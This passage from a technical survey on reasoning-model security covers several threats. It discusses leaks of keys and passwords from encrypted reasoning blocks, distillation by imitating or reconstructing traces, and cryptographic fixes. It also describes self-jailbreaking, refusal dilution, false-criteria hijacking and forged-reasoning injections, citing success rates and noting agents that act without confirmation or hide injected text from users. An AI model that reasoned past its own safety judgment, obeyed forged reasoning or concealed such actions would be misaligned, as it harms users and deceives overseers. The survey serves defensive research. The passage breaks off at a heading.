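$$1-(1-0.00326)^{47} \approx 14\%.$$

The actual share is about a third of that, so the leaks cluster in certain sessions. Affected sessions had three leaking blocks on average. Part of the clustering may come from unequal session lengths, since a very long session can contain several leaks and still count once. We would expect the rest if an agent that has a password keeps mentioning it.

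The 0.3% figure is probably too low, because the second judge examined only 6,950 of the 27,165 blocks that the first judge flagged. If the rest contained real items at the same rate, the share would be about 1.3%. The true share could also be lower, because the second judge was told to count doubtful cases as real.

The headline totals of 367 personal details and 182 credentials include those of invented people and accounts from benchmarks. The next table excludes the benchmark sessions and counts each distinct item once.

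| Type of item | Found in the reasoning | Absent from the visible chat |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens and private keys | 31 | 3 |
| Names | 130 | 4 |
| Postal addresses | 36 | 5 |
| E-mail addresses | 30 | 3 |
| Other personal details | 8 | 1 |
| File and repository paths | 279 | 24 |
| Other technical identifiers | 72 | 6 |
| Other | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 704 | 64 |

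File paths make up 40% of the total, and most are far less harmful to leak than a password. The second judge's instructions excluded them, but they were probably counted anyway because the judge accepted a whole group of flagged values if any one of them was real. The 126 credentials are more serious, because anyone who holds an API key can use the owner's account, often at the owner's expense.

The 64 items in the last column appeared only in the reasoning blocks. TechTalks describes all of them as credentials, but only 16 are. The 64 items may have entered the reasoning from the agent's stored memory, or the user may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing without being able to delete them from the block. The other 640 items also appeared in the visible chat, so the blocks exposed nothing new in those logs. But even if every user had later removed every key from the visible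 text, all 62 keys would have remained in the blocks.

Cleaning up a session can itself cause a leak. When a user asked an agent to anonymise its work, the model often reread the conversation and listed in its reasoning the values it had to remove. Das and colleagues saw gpt-oss-20b do the same with an employee's details. In these logs, however, the list was in an encrypted block, so the user could not see it and the company's own security software could not scan it for passwords.

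People chose to make these sessions public. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive data, which is plausible, but they did not measure this.

### Training on imitations and reconstructions

Closing the flaw protects the real traces. It does less against distillation, because a student can learn from reasoning that only resembles the teacher's.

Lu and colleagues use a method they call Reasoning Exposure Prompting to induce a visible imitation of the reasoning. They tested it on open-weight models, whose real traces they could record for comparison, and trained a student model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each kind of material. They also tested trace inversion, the method of Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, in which a separately trained model reconstructs the trace. The table shows the student's accuracy when the teacher was Qwen3-14B. JEE mathematics is the mathematics part of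 JEEBench, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Training material | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | JEE mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 2.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Answers only | 25.5% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 17.6% |
| Summaries of the traces | 69.3% | 8.9% | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Visible imitations | 72.4% | 13.3% | 33.5% | 18.3% |
| Reconstructed traces | 72.0% | 20.0% | 23.9% | 2.6% |
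| Real traces | 70.3% | 13.3% | 48.5% | 14.7% |

The imitations did about as well as the real traces on three of the four tests and much worse on JEE mathematics. Keeping only the imitations that ended in a correct answer raised the MATH500 result to 75.8%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by about three points.

Lu and colleagues report that students trained on their best imitations reached 96.7% of the average accuracy of students trained on real traces. But the student had about 80% of that accuracy before any training, so the imitations produced roughly 84% of the improvement that real traces did. Lu and colleagues also chose the best version of each student by its results on the same tests, which inflates all the reported scores. They did not try the method on closed commercial models, where it may work less well. Even among open-weight models, the visible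 reasoning resembled the hidden reasoning much less in some than in others.

Zhang and colleagues did test a closed model, GPT-5.4 mini. They built the model that reconstructs its traces using example traces from an open helper model, either DeepSeek-R1 or a weak 1.5-billion-parameter version of it. The student was again Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
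| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| The weak helper's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Traces reconstructed with the weak helper | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Traces reconstructed with R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction clearly beat training on the answers or the summaries. But the attacker already has the helper's traces, so training on those is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, reconstruction with the weak helper added 10 points on MATH500 and 12 on JEEBench. With R1 as the helper, it added four points on MATH500 and nothing on JEEBench, and a different student, Llama 3.1 8B, did better on both when trained on R1's own traces. The closed model, GPT-5.4 mini, is only about as strong as R1, so it had little to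 add. Reconstruction should therefore help most when the closed model is much better than any openly available model. The experiment did not test this case, which is also the one that worries providers most.

None of the reconstructed traces improved programming performance. However, the 10,000 requests to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173, and mathematics results kept rising with more requests, from 67.0% with 5,000 to 80.8% with 15,000.

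An inaccurate reconstruction can still be useful. When R1 was both the helper and the teacher, student models sometimes learned more from reconstructed traces than from R1's real ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dead ends and reversals in real traces, which a model that already has the answer tends to leave out.

### Defences against distillation

Zhang and colleagues discuss two defences, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, which alter a model's reasoning so that it still reaches correct answers but is hard for a student model to learn from. Trace inversion avoids both because it needs only correct answers and never uses the teacher's trace. Watermarks, statistical patterns hidden in generated text, might help a provider prove afterwards that someone trained on its outputs, but nobody knows whether they survive reconstruction and further training.

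Lu and colleagues tried three defences against visible imitations. Two prompt-based defences made little difference. Training in the style of SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, was more effective. It reduced the share of replies that gave the attacker reasoning and an answer in a usable form from 78% to 50% for Qwen3-14B, but only from nearly 100% to 87% for Qwen3-32B.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that providers look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find with other providers and cloud companies, and subtly change their responses to suspected distillers. Changing the answers could also make trace inversion less effective, because it relies on correct answers. But the provider would also give worse answers to any honest customer it wrongly suspected, without telling them.

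### Fixing the encrypted blocks

The simplest fix is to keep the traces on the provider's servers and give the customer only a random identifier. A stolen log would then contain nothing to decrypt. But the provider would have to store and manage a lot of data, and could not easily offer zero data retention.

A provider that wants to keep sending blocks to customers can bind each one to its context. The simplest step is to include the user's identity in the associated data $d$ and reject the block if anyone else sends it. This would stop strangers from recovering the reasoning in published logs. It would also stop the planted instructions, because the victim would be sending a block that belongs to the attacker. However, users could no longer legitimately continue someone else's session with the reasoning included. The check also wouldn't help against distillation or hazardous content, where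 the attacker is the block's rightful owner.

Panfilov and colleagues propose to bind blocks to the conversation as well. The associated data of each new block would include a fingerprint

$$h_{n+1} = H(\text{user} \,\|\, \text{session} \,\|\, H(T_n \,\|\, s_2) \,\|\, s_1),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. $T_n$ is the reasoning in the previous block, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are random values, and $\|$ joins the parts together. A block taken out of its sequence would no longer fit. The difficulty is that honest software also takes blocks out of sequence. It drops old parts of a long conversation to save space, splits a session in two, or switches to a cheaper model. The proposal therefore enforces the order of the blocks that remain and does not demand a complete chain. An attacker could still replay an entire conversation from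 the start, which costs more than sending one block.

They also suggest that a server should never accept the same block twice. This is hard to combine with the present design, in which the customer's software normally returns earlier blocks with every new request. The server would at least have to keep a record of the blocks it had seen, which the design was meant to avoid by sending the blocks to the customer.

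Blocks that are already public need a different remedy. A provider can revoke the old keys and refuse every block made with them. This makes published blocks permanently useless, but it also breaks customers' stored sessions. Panfilov and colleagues recommend a transition period in which customers can have their own old blocks reissued after an identity check.

Users can protect themselves by removing the blocks before they share a log. They have to remove each block entirely, because they can't read it to redact only the sensitive parts. TechTalks advises companies to treat the blocks like passwords and strip them before logs leave their systems. It also warns that anyone who has already published such logs should assume that others can read the blocks. Any key or password that appeared in one of those sessions needs replacing, whatever the provider has done since.

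All of these measures control who can send a block, to which model and in which conversation. They can't hide the trace from the model that continues the work, because that model has to read it. A legitimate user can still ask the model to repeat the trace, and the only safeguard is the model's training to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call the blocks "semi-hidden" at best and recommend training models to refuse such requests, in addition to the cryptographic repairs.

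The length of a hidden reasoning trace can reveal information even if nobody reads the trace. Matthew Green put a secret into an application's instructions, told the model never to reveal it, and then made the amount of reasoning depend on one bit of the secret at a time. The visible replies revealed nothing, but over 80 trials the size of the encrypted blocks distinguished the ones from the zeros in an eight-bit secret. Response time gave a very similar signal, which any user of a chat window can measure. Better encryption would not prevent this leak. To prevent it, the model would have to decide whether a request is acceptable before reasoning about the secret, and that decision often takes reasoning as well.

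## Inputs that lead the model's own reasoning astray

An attacker can influence a reasoning trace even when it is hidden. The attacker changes only the prompt, which can determine what the model reasons about or which criteria it uses to decide. The model still writes every step of the trace, and the attack affects the answer partly through those steps. The next section covers forged reasoning, a separate method in which the attacker supplies text that the model treats as its own.

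An ordinary jailbreak only has to disguise a forbidden request so that the model doesn't refuse it, and it can work on a model that doesn't reason. The attacks described here need the reasoning, because they occupy it with something else or give it a false standard to apply. One way to distinguish the two kinds is to repeat the attack with the reasoning turned off, although many attacks both disguise the request and manipulate the reasoning.

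### Models that talk themselves out of refusing

A model can also reason its way past its own safety training when the user has not tried to deceive it. Yong and Bach (2025) call this "self-jailbreaking". For example, a model asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop may assume that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then answer.

One study used 313 plainly harmful requests to compare open-weight reasoning models from 2025 with the ordinary models they were built from. The ordinary models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. The reasoning models, which had further training on subjects such as mathematics and programming, gave harmful answers to 60% to 95%. The threshold for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so these figures include fairly mild answers. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a reasoning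 trace in which the model explained away the danger.

The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaks, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, and when Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an even higher share in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They ran 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, and in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the risk in its trace before answering. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. Across five models, in 57% to 59% of these traces, the model decided that a warning would be enough and answered anyway. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, and in the rest, contradictory conditions in the prompt confused it.

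The two studies measure different things. Mao and colleagues include any unsafe answer that follows a recognised risk, and WildJailbreak tests resistance to jailbreaks, so many of their cases involved an attacker. Yong and Bach's plain requests are better evidence that a model can do this without one. Their result also affects how to interpret attack success rates, because a model that already answers most harmful requests will answer most disguised ones too. An attack's success rate therefore means little without the rate at which the model answers the same requests undisguised.

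### The case for longer reasoning

Many researchers expect more reasoning to make a model safer. Safety rules are general, and a model that has to answer at once may not recognize that a rule covers an attacker's unusual request. With time to reason, it can work out which instructions have authority, recall the rule and apply it.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) provided the main evidence for this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They name four conditions for a safe response under attack. A rule must exist, and the model must be able to separate the parts of its context, know the rule, and be able to apply it to an unfamiliar case. They claim only that longer reasoning helps with applying the rule. They compare the model to a judge, who decides more reliably with more time but can't fix a vague law.

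One study tested o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct result plus one, or seven times the correct result. For an attack of any fixed strength, the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

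Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three middle levels required similar numbers of attempts (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). Attacks that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

The benefit was smaller where the rule was unclear. Longer reasoning improved resistance to a set of 35 known jailbreaks, but it made little difference when an automated attacker could freely reword harmful requests. The rewording often removed the harmful intent, so it was debatable whether an answer broke the rules. Within most levels, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of replies with the longest reasoning than on typical ones. The extra length may not have caused these failures, since a confusing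 attack could cause both.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same division in 12 open-weight models with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions in about 35% of cases with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever its budget. In the test with planted instructions, the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow them, so it had a clear rule to apply.

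More recent models show a similar pattern. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts between instructions of different priority, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. Two Claude models did worse at low effort than without reasoning, then recovered at higher settings. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) responded harmlessly to 98.45% of plainly harmful requests without extended reasoning and 99.06% with it, a difference within the margins of error.

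*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model complied with more harmful requests when allowed longer reasoning traces, and with the fewest when reasoning was off. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. This would explain large gains in o1 and small ones in a model with little safety training, but not why the DeepSeek-R1 models got worse.

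### Refusal dilution

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long reasoning about something harmless can itself weaken a refusal. They call this refusal dilution.

Their pilot study gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned naturally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length. These differences are too large to be chance, but length may not be the only cause. The instruction to reason step by step may itself push the model towards completing the task. The pilot also didn't fill the trace with harmless material, so the model was presumably reasoning about the harmful request. The result could therefore just as well be self-jailbreaking, which Yong and Bach observed in the closely related s1.1 models.

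The later experiments address dilution more directly, through the refusal direction. This is a direction in a model's internal activations whose strength tracks whether the model will refuse. Arditi and colleagues had identified it in ordinary language models in 2024. Zhao and colleagues found it in Qwen3-14B much as SALT finds its steering vector, but from harmful and harmless instructions. If $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, the refusal component is the part of the activation at the last token, $h_{\text{last}}$, that lies along it:

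$$R = \langle h_{\text{last}}, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle.$$

Two interventions show that the direction controls refusal rather than just correlating with it. Removing the direction from the activations raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

To measure the effect of length, they put the same puzzle before every request and recorded the model's reasoning about it, which was 47,000 tokens long. They made shorter versions, down to 1,000 tokens, by cutting out the middle, and measured $R$ after each. For harmful requests, $R$ fell as the reasoning got longer, mostly in the later layers of the network. For harmless requests, it barely changed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same trend over a smaller range of lengths.

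This is good evidence that the refusal signal weakens while the model works on the puzzle. But the measurement stops before the model turns to the request, and reasoning about the request could restore the signal.

A toy calculation shows why length might matter. Suppose that a harmful request takes up 50 tokens of a 500-token prompt. After $n$ tokens of reasoning, its share of the context is

$$s(n) = \frac{50}{500 + n}.$$

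| Tokens of reasoning | Request's share of the context (toy example) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% |
| 4,000 | 1.1% |
| 47,000 | 0.1% |

A real model doesn't spread its attention evenly over the context, so these shares do not predict when it will stop refusing. Zhao and colleagues measured the ratio of the model's attention on the harmful part of the prompt to its attention on the puzzle part. This ratio fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000, a decline of 17%. In the toy example it would stay constant, because both parts of the prompt keep the same length and lose attention in proportion. The measured decline therefore indicates that, in addition to crowding, the model shifts its attention from the harmful request towards the puzzle.

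They also disabled some of the attention heads, the parts of the model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. The refusal component weakened more when they disabled the heads with the largest decline in attention to the request than when they disabled random heads. These heads evidently support refusal, but disabling them is a much larger change than a 17% decline in attention.

On 100 harmful requests, an attack built on this idea succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet, all released in 2025. But the attack also disguises the request, so these results don't show how much of its success comes from the length of the reasoning. Separating the two effects would require testing the same disguise with a short reasoning trace.

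The test on GPT-5-mini, also from 2025, comes closest to this. The attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. These differences are only two to four requests, so they could easily be chance. The effort setting doesn't fix the length of the trace, but the result supports neither side, since raising the effort neither protected the model nor made it clearly more vulnerable.

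### How much of a refusal is in the trace

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction in the activations fully controls refusal, in which case the content of the trace would hardly matter. They used an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the trace.

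| Activations | Trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | 0% |
| Steered | Original | 39% |
| Steered | None | 70% |
| Steered | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Normal | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering worked much better without the original trace, so that trace had made the model less likely to comply. A trace written under steering was enough by itself to make the model comply with almost half of the requests. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the text of the trace. For at least some requests, an attacker who can change the model's trace does not need access to its activations. However, Yang and colleagues tested only one small model.

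*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* casts doubt on how much deliberation there is for such inputs to disrupt. In four open-weight models, a simple classifier could predict from the activation at the first token of the trace whether the model would eventually refuse. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also cut traces off after 20% of their length and generated eight answers from each, which nearly always agreed. Forcing the models to reason longer didn't change this pattern.

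For these prompts, the model seems to make most of its decision when it reads the request, so long reasoning can do little to improve or weaken a refusal. This is compatible with refusal dilution, because the prompts did not first lead the model through a long unrelated puzzle. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in poorly aligned models the refusal signal stayed level through the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the end, while better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Refusals may well fail in several ways, with gradual dilution limited to traces that an attacker has filled with other work.

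### The same task, judged by a false standard

An attacker can also leave the task unchanged and alter the criteria the model uses to make its decision. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) defines this attack by three conditions: the task instruction stays the same, the planted text doesn't directly command a result or a new task, and the model's decision changes. The restaurant page in the booking example, which claims that the venue must know every guest's age, works this way. So does a spam e-mail stating that only messages with links now count as spam, because the filter still classifies messages as spam or not, but uses the spammer's rule.

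Liu and colleagues tested the attack on spam, toxic comments and negative reviews, and counted how often it reversed a correct decision. Against Gemma 3 27B, it succeeded in 94% to 96% of cases when the text contained both the false criteria and a worked argument that applied them to reach the wrong label. Including that argument comes close to forging reasoning, and it nearly breaks the condition that the text must not command a result. The criteria alone reversed 46% to 58% of correct decisions, which is a better estimate of the effect of a false standard.

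Defences against prompt injection look mainly for text that gives the model a new task, so they can miss this attack. On the reviews, a defensive instruction in the prompt cut the success rate of one conventional injection from 100% to 1.6%, but left the criteria attack at 94%. Two defences that retrain the model did better. The criteria attack succeeded in 47% to 59% of cases under StruQ, which teaches a model to take instructions only from a separate channel, and in 15% to 55% under SecAlign. On spam, however, a conventional injection was harder to stop than the criteria attack under SecAlign, succeeding in 85% of cases.

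Liu and colleagues added a further instruction, such as a required output format, to check that the model was still doing its original task. Under the criteria attack, Gemma followed this instruction 98% of the time in three of four tests, compared with at most 49% under the conventional injections. An operator who checks only whether the model is following instructions would therefore miss the attack. But the attack reduced the model's attention to the original instruction, and a detector that measures attention could still tell most attacked inputs from clean ones.

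These were short classification tasks, and they don't show whether reasoning makes a model more or less likely to accept a false standard. Testing this would require comparing similar models with and without reasoning.

### Reasoning from poisoned sources

Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, made such a comparison with two variants of Qwen3 30B and three invented job applicants. Both variants first chose the strongest applicant. Wirth then hid instructions in the CV of the weakest, a former supermarket cashier applying for a data science job, and both variants recommended him.

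The ordinary variant credited him with technical experience that his CV didn't contain, which a recruiter could easily check. The reasoning variant argued from true facts, such as his native German, and wrote a more persuasive letter. Its trace contained an explicit plan to make him look good and the others bad, but the manipulation wasn't obvious in the letter. When the hidden instructions became absurd, the reasoning variant followed them more completely, and its letter revealed them by describing his basic skills as "reframed". Wirth's case study is qualitative and does not show how often either outcome occurs. The hidden text also directly commanded a result, so this was an ordinary prompt injection in which reasoning changed how well the model justified its choice.

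*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that order food, help customers in shops and book travel. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, each with and without reasoning. Reasoning made attacks through poisoned system prompts more successful for every model in all three settings, by up to 42 percentage points. It also made most attacks through falsified tool results more successful. In one of these attacks, a forged message from an ordering tool led agents to place orders without the user's confirmation.

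Reasoning sometimes helped when the false information came from elsewhere. It made Claude Haiku 4.5 less vulnerable to forged memories of earlier interactions, by 8 points in each setting. It made DeepSeek-V3.2 more vulnerable to them by 5 to 14 points, and Qwen-Plus by 6 to 26. Malicious requests from the user succeeded less often against Kimi-K2 when it reasoned, but much more often against Qwen-Plus. Each setting had only 50 tasks per type of attack, so the 8-point improvement for Claude Haiku 4.5 represents four tasks, but chance is a less likely explanation because the result was the same in all three settings.

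Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to trust. The agents treat system prompts and tool results as authoritative, so they reason from the false information and justify acting on it. They give less authority to memories and users' claims, and some models use their reasoning to check them. The largest increases also required the most access, because the attacker had to alter the agent's instructions. Reasoning had smaller effects for text that an outsider could plant in a product description, ranging from a 6-point improvement for DeepSeek-V3.2 to an 18-point deterioration for Qwen-Plus.

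## Outside text that the model takes for its own reasoning

The attacks in the previous section leave the model to write its whole trace itself. In thought injection, the attacker supplies text that the model treats as its own earlier reasoning. Models have some training in doubting what strangers tell them, but they normally act on conclusions that they seem to have reached already. The attack has three variants, which need different kinds of access:

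- Forged reasoning is text in a message, web page or document that imitates a reasoning trace. The attacker controls only that text, so a stranger can do it.
- Pre-filled reasoning goes into the place where the model's trace belongs, and the model continues from there. The attacker needs control of the model, or an interface that accepts such text, and is therefore usually the operator or a customer.
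- Tampering changes steps in a trace that a model really wrote. An operator can do this in place, while anyone else has to hand the altered trace back in a later message.

The planted encrypted blocks described earlier are a form of pre-filled reasoning in which the victim's own software delivers the text.

An ordinary prompt injection gives the model an instruction. In the booking example, the attacker would add a line to the restaurant's page instructing the assistant to enter the guest's age. With forged reasoning, the attacker would instead add a passage that reads like the assistant's own notes, in which it has already checked the privacy rules and decided that the age may go in the form. Attackers can combine the two, so to separate their effects, researchers need to compare attacks that have the same goal, with and without the forged reasoning.

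### How a model tells who is speaking

A model receives a single stream of tokens, in which tags mark where each part comes from. The usual roles are the system prompt, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and tool output. Each has a different authority. The model should follow the user's instructions, treat tool output only as information, and build on its own reasoning.

In principle the tags are hard to counterfeit. The software writes them with special tokens that nothing else can produce, so a web page containing the same characters yields only ordinary text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a network with just two layers could identify the speaker by finding the latest special token and reading the role after it. But training doesn't force a model to learn this rule. In ordinary conversations, users'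 messages, tool output and reasoning each have a recognizable style, so a model can identify the speaker correctly nearly every time from the style of the text.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that when text sounds like a trusted role, models largely give it that role's authority, whatever its tag. They call this role confusion.

Their main instrument is the role probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in the tags of all five roles in turn, and trained the probe to tell which tags surrounded a token. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the difference that the tags make. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, its score for the reasoning role is

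$$P(\text{reasoning} \mid h_t).$$

Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b (2025). With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. With no tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside the user's tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as the user's text.

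It may seem odd that a probe trained only on tags responds to style. As a simplification, suppose that the tag and the style each add a vector to the activation, so that $h_t = h_0 + a_{\text{tag}} + s_{\text{style}}$. The probe's score for reasoning then depends on the weighted sum

$$w \cdot h_t = w \cdot h_0 + w \cdot a_{\text{tag}} + w \cdot s_{\text{style}}.$$

In training, the style was the same for every tag, so $w$ captured the effect of the tags. If reasoning-like wording shifts the activation in the same direction as the reasoning tag, it also raises the score. The 85% under the user's tags means that the wording shifted the activation much more than the tags shifted it the other way.

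The probe measures only the direction $w$, so the model might still record the tag in other directions. The result is good evidence that tag and style share a signal in which style dominates, but weaker evidence that the model no longer records the tag at all.

The 85% also comes from one conversation with one model. Ye and colleagues ran a wider test on 200 conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but it concerned users' text. Even inside tool tags, this text scored 76% to 88% as the user's and at most 20% as tool output.

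### Forged reasoning and its style

Ye and colleagues tested whether the confusion affects the behaviour of six OpenAI models from 2025 by attaching forged reasoning to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three sizes of GPT-5 with 17% to 52%.

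A second test placed the text in a web page, where an outsider could have written it. An agent had to summarise the page, which contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except against gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. When forged reasoning was added to support the command, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts.

These results show that the forgeries work, but not why. The forged text also contains an argument, which might have been persuasive on its own. Two further tests address this possibility.

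In the first experiment, another language model reworded each forgery, keeping the argument but removing the phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning. The attack's average success rate on the harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%. In the second experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the style but replaced the argument with an absurd one, in which permission depended on a detail such as the colour of the user's shirt. Absurd justifications succeeded in 60% of cases, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

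Style explains the fall of 51 points better than damage to the argument does, at least for these models. The rewording in the first test may have weakened the argument slightly, but the second test shows that a ridiculous argument works almost as well as a sensible one, so a slight weakening can hardly account for such a large fall.

The probe's scores fit this account. Forged reasoning had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded in 9% of those with the lowest scores and 90% of those with the highest. Half of the attempts used the reworded versions, which had both low scores and low success rates, so this trend partly repeats the first test and adds less evidence than it seems to.

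The evidence from ordinary prompt injections is more independent. Ye and colleagues embedded one fixed command in 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user, and measured how strongly the command scored as the user's. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Among the framings that stated the text was the user's, those with higher scores also succeeded more often. The command was always the same, so its content can't explain the difference.

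### An agent study with the target's own style

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, November 2026) tested forged reasoning on two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. An agent on an isolated network had to summarise a business document that contained hidden text. The text was meant to make the agent either give an outside machine control of its computer or add malicious code to a shared repository. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the whole malicious task.

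The hidden text came in three versions. One was a plain set of instructions, and the other two imitated the reasoning of MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. Each version appeared with and without typed thinking tags around it. There were 50 runs per combination and 1,200 in total. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for taking control of the computer and the second is for the repository.

| Hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5, tags | MiniMax-M2.5, no tags | GLM-5.2, tags | GLM-5.2, no tags |
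|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning style | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM's reasoning style | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Plain instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The plain instructions failed in all 400 of their runs, so their true success rate under these conditions is very probably below 1%. MiniMax-M2.5 was far more vulnerable than GLM-5.2. Each model was more vulnerable to text in its own style than to text in the other's, except that almost every attack on GLM-5.2 failed in the repository task.

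The comparison doesn't isolate style as cleanly as Ye and colleagues' rewording does. Illendula and colleagues obtained each imitation from traces the models wrote when openly asked to do the tasks, so it contained the target's own plan as well as its style. A model may carry out its own plan more easily. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest exchanging plans and styles between models to separate the two effects. The plain version also presented the task as a security exercise, and training may have made models less susceptible to that disguise.

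Forged reasoning was also harder for the user to notice. The agents' final replies failed to mention plain instructions in at most 18% of runs, but they failed to mention text in the target model's own style and tags in 68% to 100%, depending on the model and task. In the first task, GLM-5.2 failed to mention text in MiniMax's style in 92% of runs with the tags and 22% without them. But removing the tags made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly less likely to mention text in GLM's style, so tags don't consistently hide an attack.

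### Removing the tags

Stripping typed tags from incoming text, a seemingly easy defence, cut the success of MiniMax's own style against MiniMax-M2.5 to about a fifth. A separate experiment by Illendula and colleagues shows that the benefit depends on the model and that some of the remaining leaks may be harder to see.

The system prompt contained 150 invented bank customers' records and a rule against disclosing them. In each run, the attacker sent one message containing a short injected text and a request for the data. The experiment tested 100 such messages on each of three models, ten times with tags and ten times without, for a total of 6,000 runs. A run counted as a leak if any protected value appeared in full in the trace or the answer.

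| Model | Leaks per 1,000 runs with tags | Leaks per 1,000 runs without tags |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 134 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 135 | 98 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 106 | 118 |

The difference for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the messages imitated administrators' orders or access logs instead of reasoning, so these rates cover more than thought injection.

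Over both conditions, 20.8% of the leaking runs leaked only in the trace. Without tags, this share was 28.9% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 33.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, but total leaks fell, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more trace-only leaks. Estimates derived from the percentages show that removing the tags reduced trace-only leaks in GLM-5.3-Flash from about 19 to 11 per 1,000 runs. In Qwen3.8-27B, they rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000, while leaks that reached the answer fell from about 117 to 65. For Qwen3.8-27B, removing the tags seems to have moved some leaks from the answer into the trace, where a filter on answers would miss them.

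### Reasoning pre-filled through an interface

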